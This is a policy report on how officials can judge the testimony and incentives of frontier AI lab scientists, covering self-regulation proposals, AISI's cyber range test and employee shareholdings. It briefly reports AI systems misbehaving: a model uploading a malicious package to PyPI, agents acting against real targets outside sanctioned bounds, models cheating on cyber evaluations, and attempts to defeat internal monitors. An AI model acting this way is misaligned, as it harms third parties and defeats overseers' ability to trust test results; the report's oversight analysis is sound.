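# How governments can weigh what AI company scientists tell them

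## What AI company scientists know and why governments depend on them

Governments that make rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) get much of their information from scientists who work for the companies that build it. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, and these scientists run tests that nobody else has run on models that are not yet available to anyone else. Their salaries come from companies that stand to gain or lose from the rules, and they often own shares in those companies. Legislators, officials and their advisers therefore have to decide how far to believe these scientists and what part to give them in making policy.

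In the first week of December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with its rival OpenAI that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and said the public faced no immediate threat. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cyber authorities had given the public a similar reassurance, which they said they had reached "in consultation with these technology companies".

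Suppose an official has to decide whether one of those unreleased models is too dangerous to sell. The NSA employs many mathematicians, who can check the mathematics of a weakness once a company discloses it. But they can't tell from the mathematics alone how many attempts the model needed, how much a human expert steered it, or whether a slightly better model would find ten more weaknesses. The official has to ask the people who ran the model, all of whom may work for the company that made it.

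People further from the companies had less to go on. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security specialist Soghoian (2026) wrote that the public and the profession were working from "breadcrumbs". One engineer worked backwards from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance flagged, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier passed on what a reliable source had told him. As Soghoian understood it, the people who did know were sworn to secrecy.

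Officials act on judgements of this kind. In June 2026 Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US directive against their use by foreign nationals (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Customers lost the models needlessly if the danger was small, but lifting the restrictions too soon would have been the worse mistake if it was large.

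### Who speaks for a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Definitions vary a little. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses capability alone, which is easier for officials to apply because they don't have to settle whether a model is dangerous before deciding which companies count.

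Several kinds of people speak to governments on behalf of AI labs, and they know different things. Executives decide what to release and when. They see across the whole company, but they get much of their technical knowledge from staff. Capability researchers train the models and make them stronger, so they know best how a model was made and what the next one may do. Safety researchers look for dangers and try to reduce them. Policy staff deal with governments and draft the company's positions, usually based on what the researchers tell them. In this report, "company scientist" means a researcher or engineer on a lab's staff, including capability and safety researchers but not executives or policy staff.

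In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in general terms about the need for a plan. An unnamed company official described briefings to the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Logan Graham, who heads the red team, which attacks the company's own models to learn what harm they could do, provided the technical detail. He also predicted that other companies would release comparable models within six to 18 months. Graham knew the test results from his own team's work, but his prediction was an informed guess because it concerned other companies' laboratories.

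Job titles do not always place people in a single category. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) identifies Jack Clark, who confirmed that Anthropic had briefed the administration on Mythos, as both a co-founder and the company's head of public benefit. Clark is an executive by rank, but briefing governments is policy work.

Former employees no longer answer to a manager at the lab, though they may still hold its shares or owe it confidentiality. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had Mythos 5 in use by June, so a researcher who left in March could have known an early version of Mythos Preview but probably knew nothing about how Mythos 5 behaved.

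### What people inside can know

Most obviously, company scientists know the results from unreleased models. These come largely from capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, especially anything dangerous. Axios reported that in one test, Mythos Preview reproduced software flaws and wrote working demonstrations of how to exploit them on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. Anthropic published a system card, a document describing the model and its test results, so outsiders could read the scores even though most of them could not use the model. Some models are never released. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 report covered a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and meant for internal use only.

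Training methods and training mistakes are even harder to see from outside. According to the same commentary, the matters in the August report include direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A customer using the finished model would have had little chance of discovering either.

Company scientists also know about internal incidents, many of which involve misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. In one incident Anthropic described, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model's written reasoning repeatedly expressed a belief that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anyone can study this transcript because Anthropic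 published it, but outsiders cannot tell how many others a company keeps private. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged in a report that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Judging that requires knowing who noticed what and when, which only internal records reveal.

A lab that runs its own models also has usage records, and its staff can learn from them what customers and attackers ask for. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic has reported attempts by hacking groups, some linked to the Chinese government, to use Claude in real attacks. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, has no such records for copies on other people's machines.

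AI companies also keep their release plans private unless something goes wrong. The public learned about Mythos through a data leak in late March 2026, but Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24. A regulator who relied on announcements would have started more than a month behind them.

Disagreements among staff are probably the least visible of all, because a company normally presents a single position in public. Risk reports are a partial exception. In these, a developer publicly describes the dangers its models pose and explains why it judges them acceptable. In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) assessed the chance of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions and included a review by an internal team whose job is to stress-test such arguments. The company redacted some of the text before publication.

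### Why governments cannot simply look for themselves

When a regulated firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, economists call it an information asymmetry. The April briefings on Mythos Preview are an example, since the agencies heard about the model's risks from the company that made it. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* gives the usual reasons for the asymmetry. Regulators have small budgets compared with industry's research spending, they struggle to recruit and keep technical staff, and intellectual property rights restrict their access to much of the information they would want. The stronger claim that outsiders could not understand the models even with full access is much more open to dispute.

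This dependence continues even when a government and a company are on bad terms. In April 2026 the White House was discussing using Mythos Preview inside the federal government while the administration was trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

One remedy is to use outside evaluators, which test models or review safety claims without being part of the developer. METR, a research nonprofit, reviewed the Opus 4 risk report, and the UK government has its own AI Security Institute. However good their testers are, such bodies depend on others for access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British institute until US officials had made sure that American systems were secure, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's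 *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). As Kelly (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

Rival companies have the skill to check one another, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so in the summer of 2025. But Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that they tested only publicly available models. This left out unreleased models, which officials most need to hear about. The US government's testing framework for frontier models is voluntary. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so legislators and foreign governments could not see what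 the companies had agreed to show.

### Interest and influence

A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias an expert's judgement, whether or not it does. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, had to persuade investors that business was growing while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. A researcher who owns shares in either firm and calls a model safe has a conflict of interest, but the claim may still be correct.

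Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence leads to policy that harms the public interest. von Knebel gives the example of Boeing, which lobbied for decades to be allowed to certify its own aircraft, an arrangement that contributed to the 737 MAX disasters. The definition excludes good rules that please an industry and bad rules that result from haste or ignorance rather than lobbying.

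In information capture, a firm influences regulators by controlling the evidence they see. It can overwhelm an agency with complex material or show it only selected parts of what the firm holds. The conditions for this existed with the cryptography findings of December 2026, because the agencies were consulting the companies about the companies' own discoveries, but nobody has shown that it happened.

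Industry can influence government through people as well as documents, including through the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulated industry and the government bodies that oversee it. Another of von Knebel's examples is the US Federal Communications Commission, which repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017 under a chairman who had once been a lawyer for Verizon, a company subject to those rules. The chairman's career history is a reason to look harder at the decision, but it does not prove why the chairman made it.

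### Three questions to keep apart

An official listening to a company scientist has to ask whether the scientist knows the subject, whether they are being candid, and whether they should have a say in the rules. It is easy to treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others. For example, owning shares in the company is a reason to question a scientist's candour but not their knowledge, and their knowledge is not a reason to let them write the standard.

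Even scientists inside an AI company have limited knowledge of its models. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review to look for misalignment before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, stressed in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review, in monitored internal use. A safety researcher asked about the model the day after the review could therefore have given a government an honest but wrong answer.

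Unclear wording and omissions can mislead a government even when nobody lies. Three days after issuing its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) amended it to make clear that its red team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. To its credit, the company corrected the wording itself, but readers of the first version could not have spotted the problem. A company may also have a good reason to withhold information, as with the cryptographic methods, but outsiders still cannot tell what else it is withholding.

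Scientists' candour matters more when their claims are harder for others to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) contrasts two cryptographic results that the company had announced that summer. The first was a complete attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Anthropic could share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovered keys, so an official could accept such a result from almost anybody. The second was a subtler speed-up in attacking AES, a widely used cipher, and was much harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps in such cases, though a human expert often still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

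Expertise alone does not settle whether an expert should have a say in the rules, because that is partly a question of authority. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.), whose 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, judged that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. It proposed safety standards, reporting duties and a means of enforcement, with licences as one option. The company staff had inside knowledge of what models might do, but this gave them no special authority to say how much risk the public should accept.

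Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and that regulators lack expertise and information. They therefore recommend that governments begin with broad principles, watch closely how companies meet them, and quickly build up their own capacity. Companies would supply the methods, and the regulator would decide whether those methods were good enough.

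An official can start with how much outsiders can find out for themselves, because that determines how much has to rest on a company's word, and then consider what the company and its staff stand to gain. Next come the history of industry scientists in medicines, nuclear power and fossil fuels, and the question of how far the word of an expert with a stake in the matter should change a listener's mind. The official can then judge a company's warnings and assurances, question its witnesses in a legislature, and weigh the claims of employees who speak against it. Choosing people comes after that: checking academic advisers for industry ties, appointing company scientists to international assessments, and hiring from the labs. The official also needs to consider company researchers in Chinese policymaking separately before deciding what the evidence as a whole supports.

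## Testing the claim that only developers understand frontier models

In an interview broadcast on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 14 May 2023, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued that AI companies should set the limits on AI themselves. "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible," he said (Fortune, 2023). He added that nobody in government could get it right, according to Futurism. He proposed instead that "the key players" reach an agreement to avoid a race to the bottom (Hetzner, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*).

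Schmidt knew government well, having chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended in 2021 that the US put $40 billion into AI. He also softened his position quickly. In an October talk reported by the Harvard Gazette (2023), he said that governments would need to lead on regulation, though he expected them to struggle to foresee every misuse.

More recent versions of the claim are milder still. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, argued in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) that industry would probably have to pay for most of a new testing body, because the work needs world-class technical staff and a lot of computing power. The policy researcher Dean Ball thought, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that an ordinary government regulator would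 adapt too slowly.

Ball also gives a good example of what goes wrong when rule-makers lack inside knowledge. Several laws and orders set a fixed threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training, to decide which models to regulate. Labs then began to get large gains from extra training that taught models to reason at length. Many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting models, which were plainly at the frontier. A researcher working on such a model could have warned the drafters.

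The argument that developers should govern themselves because only they understand their models combines four claims:

1. Only developers have access to the models.
2. Only developers have the skill to judge them.
3. Building a model gives people knowledge that they cannot pass on.
4. Developers should therefore write the rules or enforce them.

### Access

The claim that only developers have access is largely true of unreleased models, but only because companies decide who else gets it. According to Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), outsiders usually get access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. A law could instead require companies to hand over the model, its test results and incident records. Officials would still have trouble asking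 for material they didn't know existed, so the requirement would work better if it covered whole classes of material, such as every evaluation of a dangerous capability, than if it let companies judge what was relevant.

Governments need no such law for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside a government department, tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. AISI found that they performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Officials can therefore estimate how soon a dangerous skill will spread beyond the leading labs without asking the labs. However, AISI cautioned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in skill.

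### Skill, and the UK institute's network test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the best evidence so far that people outside the companies can judge a frontier model. It had three OpenAI models attack Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network to date. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design.

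*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network called Zero Energy. It belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has separate domains for corporate systems, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. AISI's designers had planted a weak path for the model to find in earlier networks, but they did not plant one in Zero Energy. Each model began on a machine loaded with hacking tools and connected to the network, but had no login for the network. AISI gave it only the objective of taking administrative control of the research domain by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password.

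GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. To get in, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. As of April, the best result on an easier, weakly defended network was three complete attacks in ten attempts, by Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

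The institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to do this. For four days in November, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute worked with a version that had no active safeguards against hacking. A member of the public could not have had early access or used a version without those safeguards. All three models came from one company, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says only that the institute expects to test other labs' models in future.

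Other conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. A mistake in the router's setup also let the models fake connections from inside the network and skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first. However, AISI thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve these results. An official can safely conclude that the two Astra models can get through a hardened network on their own when nobody is actively defending it, but how they would do against a defended one is still unknown.

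The test let the British government check OpenAI's own judgement. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions, one of which is that the model can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out this level for Astra, but later rated both Astra models Critical. AISI said its results supported that rating.

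Separate tests by the security company Irregular support the same conclusion, though the scores were lower. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones in tests that used real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

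Outsiders still make mistakes, some of them serious. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an exercise in which AI agents working on a hacking challenge took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI has also reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a tester has to read through what a model did before trusting its score.

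None of this requires experience at a frontier lab, but some of AISI's staff have it. In early 2024, the institute reported that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and hired 23 researchers. By late 2025, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Governments can hire skilled people, although they find it hard to match what the labs pay.

### What people learn by building a model

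The claim that builders know things they cannot pass on is harder to test. They surely have some knowledge of this kind, such as a feel for which experiments will work or a hunch about what the next model will be able to do. Such knowledge also matters for testing, because a model's score depends on how the tester runs it. AISI has shown that letting an agent use more computing power changes which tasks it can solve. People who have worked with a model for months may know how to get more out of it than an outside tester who has four days.

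If an outside evaluator shows that a model can do something dangerous, that result is valid whether or not the developer helped, but if the evaluator finds nothing, the developer may know a better way to prompt the model. Officials should therefore want company scientists to take part, or at least to share their written methods, before accepting an outside test as evidence that a model is safe.

But most of what builders know can be passed on, at least in part. Labs do this every time they train a new recruit. OpenAI defined "Critical" clearly enough for a British institute to compare its own results with the definition. Outsiders can also investigate directly. METR conducted an on-site inquiry at OpenAI, and AISI has tried to defeat the systems AI companies use internally to monitor their own models.

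Developers also understand their models less well than Schmidt's remark suggests. Ball, who wants private bodies to oversee the labs, writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and that the complexity of current models is more like that of biological systems than ordinary software. To find out whether a model can break into a network, a company scientist has to set up a network and let the model try, as AISI did.

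### From knowing to making the rules

Even if only developers had the access, skill and know-how to understand frontier models, it would not follow that they should write the rules. Nobody else could tell whether the rules were good or whether the developers were following them. That would make self-regulation more dangerous, so evidence that only developers understand the models weakens the case for leaving companies unchecked.

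Schmidt's argument also treats the industry as a single expert. Google DeepMind's staff have no inside knowledge of OpenAI's unreleased models, so each company's special knowledge supports at most a claim to regulate itself. Schmidt also wanted an agreement to prevent a race to the bottom, which would be unnecessary if companies felt no pressure to cut corners. Inside knowledge does not relieve that pressure, but it does justify requiring officials to consult company scientists before setting a threshold or test, and to explain any decision to ignore their advice.

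Some lab heads reject self-regulation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that could block model releases from its first day. Such an agency would not necessarily be independent. The FAA, for example, granted Boeing the power to certify its own aircraft.

### Private certifiers

Ball's proposal depends less on the claim that only developers understand frontier models than on speed and incentives. The government would authorise and supervise several private bodies that certify developers. Developers that chose to take part and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm caused by customers who misused their models. Certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would examine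 the whole company rather than single models, and they could pass safety information between rival developers when antitrust law might stop them from sharing it directly.

Competition among certifiers could raise or lower standards. Developers have a reason to pick the most lenient certifier, and Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract them. But someone in government would still have to notice when a certifier had become too lenient, which would take much of the technical skill that the scheme was meant to find in the private sector. People who could have sued would have lost that remedy in exchange for a certificate whose value depends on this supervision.

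### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US stockbrokers. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit that is funded by its members' fees and operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. Its board must have more public members than industry members.

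The AI version would set benchmarks, and any organisation whose model scored above them would count as a frontier lab. Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them to reach the US market. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception, and federal agencies and national laboratories would help where security was at stake. The body's board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Hassabis would let the labs help design the early tests, but he wants the body to learn to write its own and keep them secret from the labs, so that nobody can tune a model to pass. He evidently expects outsiders to become skilled enough to write such tests.

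Demis Hassabis's plan for an AI standards body quickly won support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among those who called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Within days the White House was reportedly considering a similar body under the SEC. Hassabis hoped to launch his by the end of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026).

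FINRA's record is less encouraging. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over ordinary investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted". The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA did not apply the label to any firm in the first year, although by SLCG's count at least 13 deserved it.

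Some of these criticisms deserve more weight than others. Bennett had first-hand knowledge of the enforcement work. SLCG has an interest of its own because it advises firms that work on securities lawsuits, but it used public information that others can check. In Kahn's account, none of the critics compares FINRA with a government agency doing the same job, and such an agency might have been just as lenient. Dependence on members' money could be a bigger problem for AI. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, while a frontier AI body would collect them from only a handful, so losing any one firm's fees could cause a large budget shortfall.

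### Objections from Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raise five problems with the plan. They have the background to judge it. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST, the US standards institute. They think a body of this kind could be a reasonable answer to a real problem if its designers get the details right.

They compare the scheme's independence to that of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that graded them. They warn that even a board with a public majority can lose its independence as its public members acquire conflicts of interest. Hassabis replies that only industry money will attract enough talent and computing power, and Kahn adds that the White House will like a scheme that costs taxpayers nothing. AISI is evidence against Hassabis's argument,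 because it is part of a government department and still built a test hard enough to be useful. Nguyen and colleagues would instead divide the funding, so that only neutral funds pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the labs pay for shared testing tools.

An AI testing body would have a secrecy problem that FINRA has never had, since FINRA's examinations do not turn up national security secrets. A body that held unreleased models from every lab would also be among the most valuable targets for spies. If the security agencies took it over, the public would lose its watchdog, but if it avoided sensitive subjects, the US might learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are this kind of sensitive finding. Hassabis would bring in federal agencies for such work, which leaves open how much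 the body could publish.

Allies may not accept an American body that American companies pay for. Hassabis presents his plan as a first step towards shared international standards, but two months after he published it, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute. The three critics also doubt that the public would trust a body that tested for the risks that companies and security agencies fear but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

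An independent body is of little use if it sees only what the labs choose to show it, and most of the people who can test these models well work in the private sector. Hassabis would eventually make review compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who now directs research at the safety non-profit LawZero, understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary review but wanted a precise timetable for ending it and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

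Their last objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure these models reliably. Tests become too easy, reports leave out the uncertainty in the results, and a certificate becomes outdated when the company updates the model. Hassabis proposes refreshing the tests about once a quarter. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first Astra models tested on it beat it. Running such a test fits easily into a 30-day review, but the body would need to have the tests ready long before the model arrived, with several teams building them at once.

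### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a much less demanding accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk. Under the accord's voluntary terms, each company would set up "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's findings. The text allowed for these steps to become law later.

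Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Shrikanth Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the hacking incidents that AI companies had recently disclosed. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation. The companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had already agreed to take them.

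*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) says Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". That would take more than the accord's published steps, under which each company checks itself with an auditor's help. Rivals have the skill to test each other's models, but when OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025, they tested only models already on sale.

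An official who receives an audit under the accord should ask who chose and paid the auditors, and whether they tested unreleased models or only read the company's description of its controls. AISI needed a pre-release model with its safeguards off to check OpenAI's rating, and auditors without similar access would have to take the company's word for it.

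## Tracing what a company and its staff stand to gain

When officials have to take a company's word about a model, it helps to know what the speaker would lose by giving a different answer. For staff at a frontier lab, much of that is often the value of their shares. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. In *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, Compton (2026) put the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, although early employees probably hold far more than recent ones.

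To judge how much a company scientist stands to gain or lose from a proposed rule, an official needs to know how much of the company the scientist owns and roughly how much the rule would affect the company's value. For example, if a new testing law cut Anthropic's value by 5%, the average employee would lose about $2.2 million, but the same employee would lose nothing if investors expected the law to make no difference. The effect on the company's value can only be estimated, but it is often clear whether a rule would raise or lower it.

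### Shares and share sales

AI companies usually give employees shares in instalments over several years, a process known as vesting. Employees who leave lose any shares that have not yet vested. A researcher with unvested shares therefore has reason to want a high share price and to stay on good terms with managers, unlike a former employee who has sold all their shares.

Many employees have already sold some shares. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion. In August OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. OpenAI employees had earlier sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024.

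The same report notes that the sale by Anthropic's staff earlier in 2026 fell short of the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had wanted to buy, perhaps because employees were waiting for a better price after the listing. At the listing, Anthropic (2026) reported that existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of the 1.13 billion shares on offer, at $83 each. Those shares were worth about $2 billion, so even if every seller was an employee, the staff sold only about 1% of their holdings.

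They could not sell the rest the next day. When a company goes public, its shareholders normally agree to a "lock-up", a promise not to sell for a set period. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* described plans for longer lock-ups than usual, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) covers the filing that set the earliest resale dates. Officials should check those dates, because a scientist who gives an assurance shortly before being free to sell stands to gain or lose more from that week's share price than one who plans to hold for ten years.

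A listing also lets outsiders look up what some people at a company own. Directors, senior executives and the largest shareholders of a listed US company must report their holdings and trades. Ordinary researchers don't have to, so an official will usually have to ask what a company scientist owns. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed for a listing in June 2026, but did so confidentially, which kept the details from the public.

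Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from other businesses, so a rule on frontier models should move its share price less than it would move Anthropic's. But Google also owns part of Anthropic, a rival. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google held roughly 14%, worth about $135 billion, with a contractual limit of 15%. Google, Microsoft and five chip companies, including Nvidia, then bought another $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing. An official who asks a Google DeepMind scientist or an Nvidia engineer for a second opinion on Anthropic is asking someone whose employer owns part of it.

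### Bonuses, careers, mission and rivals

A researcher's bonus can matter more than their shares if it depends on something a proposed rule would change. For example, a bonus for releasing a model by December gives a researcher a reason to dislike a waiting period before release, while a bonus for finding flaws does not.

Career incentives are harder to trace because a scientist's next employer may not exist yet. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a capability researcher who annoys one of them loses a good share of the possible jobs. A safety researcher has more places to go, including outside evaluators and government institutes, and may have a reason to sound worried in front of those employers.

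Loyalty to a mission can be as strong as any of these. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation that must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its effects on other people and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can generally choose most of the board. The founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters but no claim on profits.

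These arrangements may make some decisions depend less on money. But an employee who sincerely believes that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead may be slow to accept evidence that its models are dangerous, and neither these arrangements nor selling the employee's shares would correct that bias.

A company's position against its rivals can change from month to month. A mandatory waiting period would hurt a lab about to release a powerful model, but it may help a lab that released one last week, because competitors would have to wait. Filings for investors are a good place to look for such competitive pressure, since investors can sue over false statements in them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow development only if the whole industry did. He also put its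 commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If the company describes the danger to a legislature in stronger terms than it used in the filing, the legislature should ask why.

### Working through a proposed law

Suppose a bill would require an outside evaluator to test each new frontier model and make the company wait 60 days before selling it.

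| Speaker | Reasons to oppose the bill | Reasons to support it | Likely direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | New models start earning later while computing bills keep arriving, and the share price may fall | Rivals have to wait too, and the company may already do much of the testing | Against, unless a rival is about to release something better |
| Safety researcher with unvested shares | The shares may lose value, and defying the company could cost the researcher the job and the unvested shares | Testing gets more time and money, and the researcher's skills become more valuable | Money against; career and convictions often in favour |
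| Policy director | The director's job is to argue the company's case, and the director probably owns shares too | A complicated law makes policy staff more important | Whichever way the company leans |
| Former employee who still holds shares | The shares may lose value | There is no manager to please, and a new employer may favour testing | Against on money alone; a new job may outweigh it |

The policy director would probably argue for the company's position whatever it was, so the director's motives are the easiest to judge and the director's claims are the least informative. The safety researcher's motives are the hardest to judge, so the official should ask how many of the researcher's shares have vested, when the researcher can sell them, and whether the researcher is likely to move to an evaluator. A researcher with $20 million in unvested shares has very different incentives from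 one who joined last month and has an offer from a government institute.

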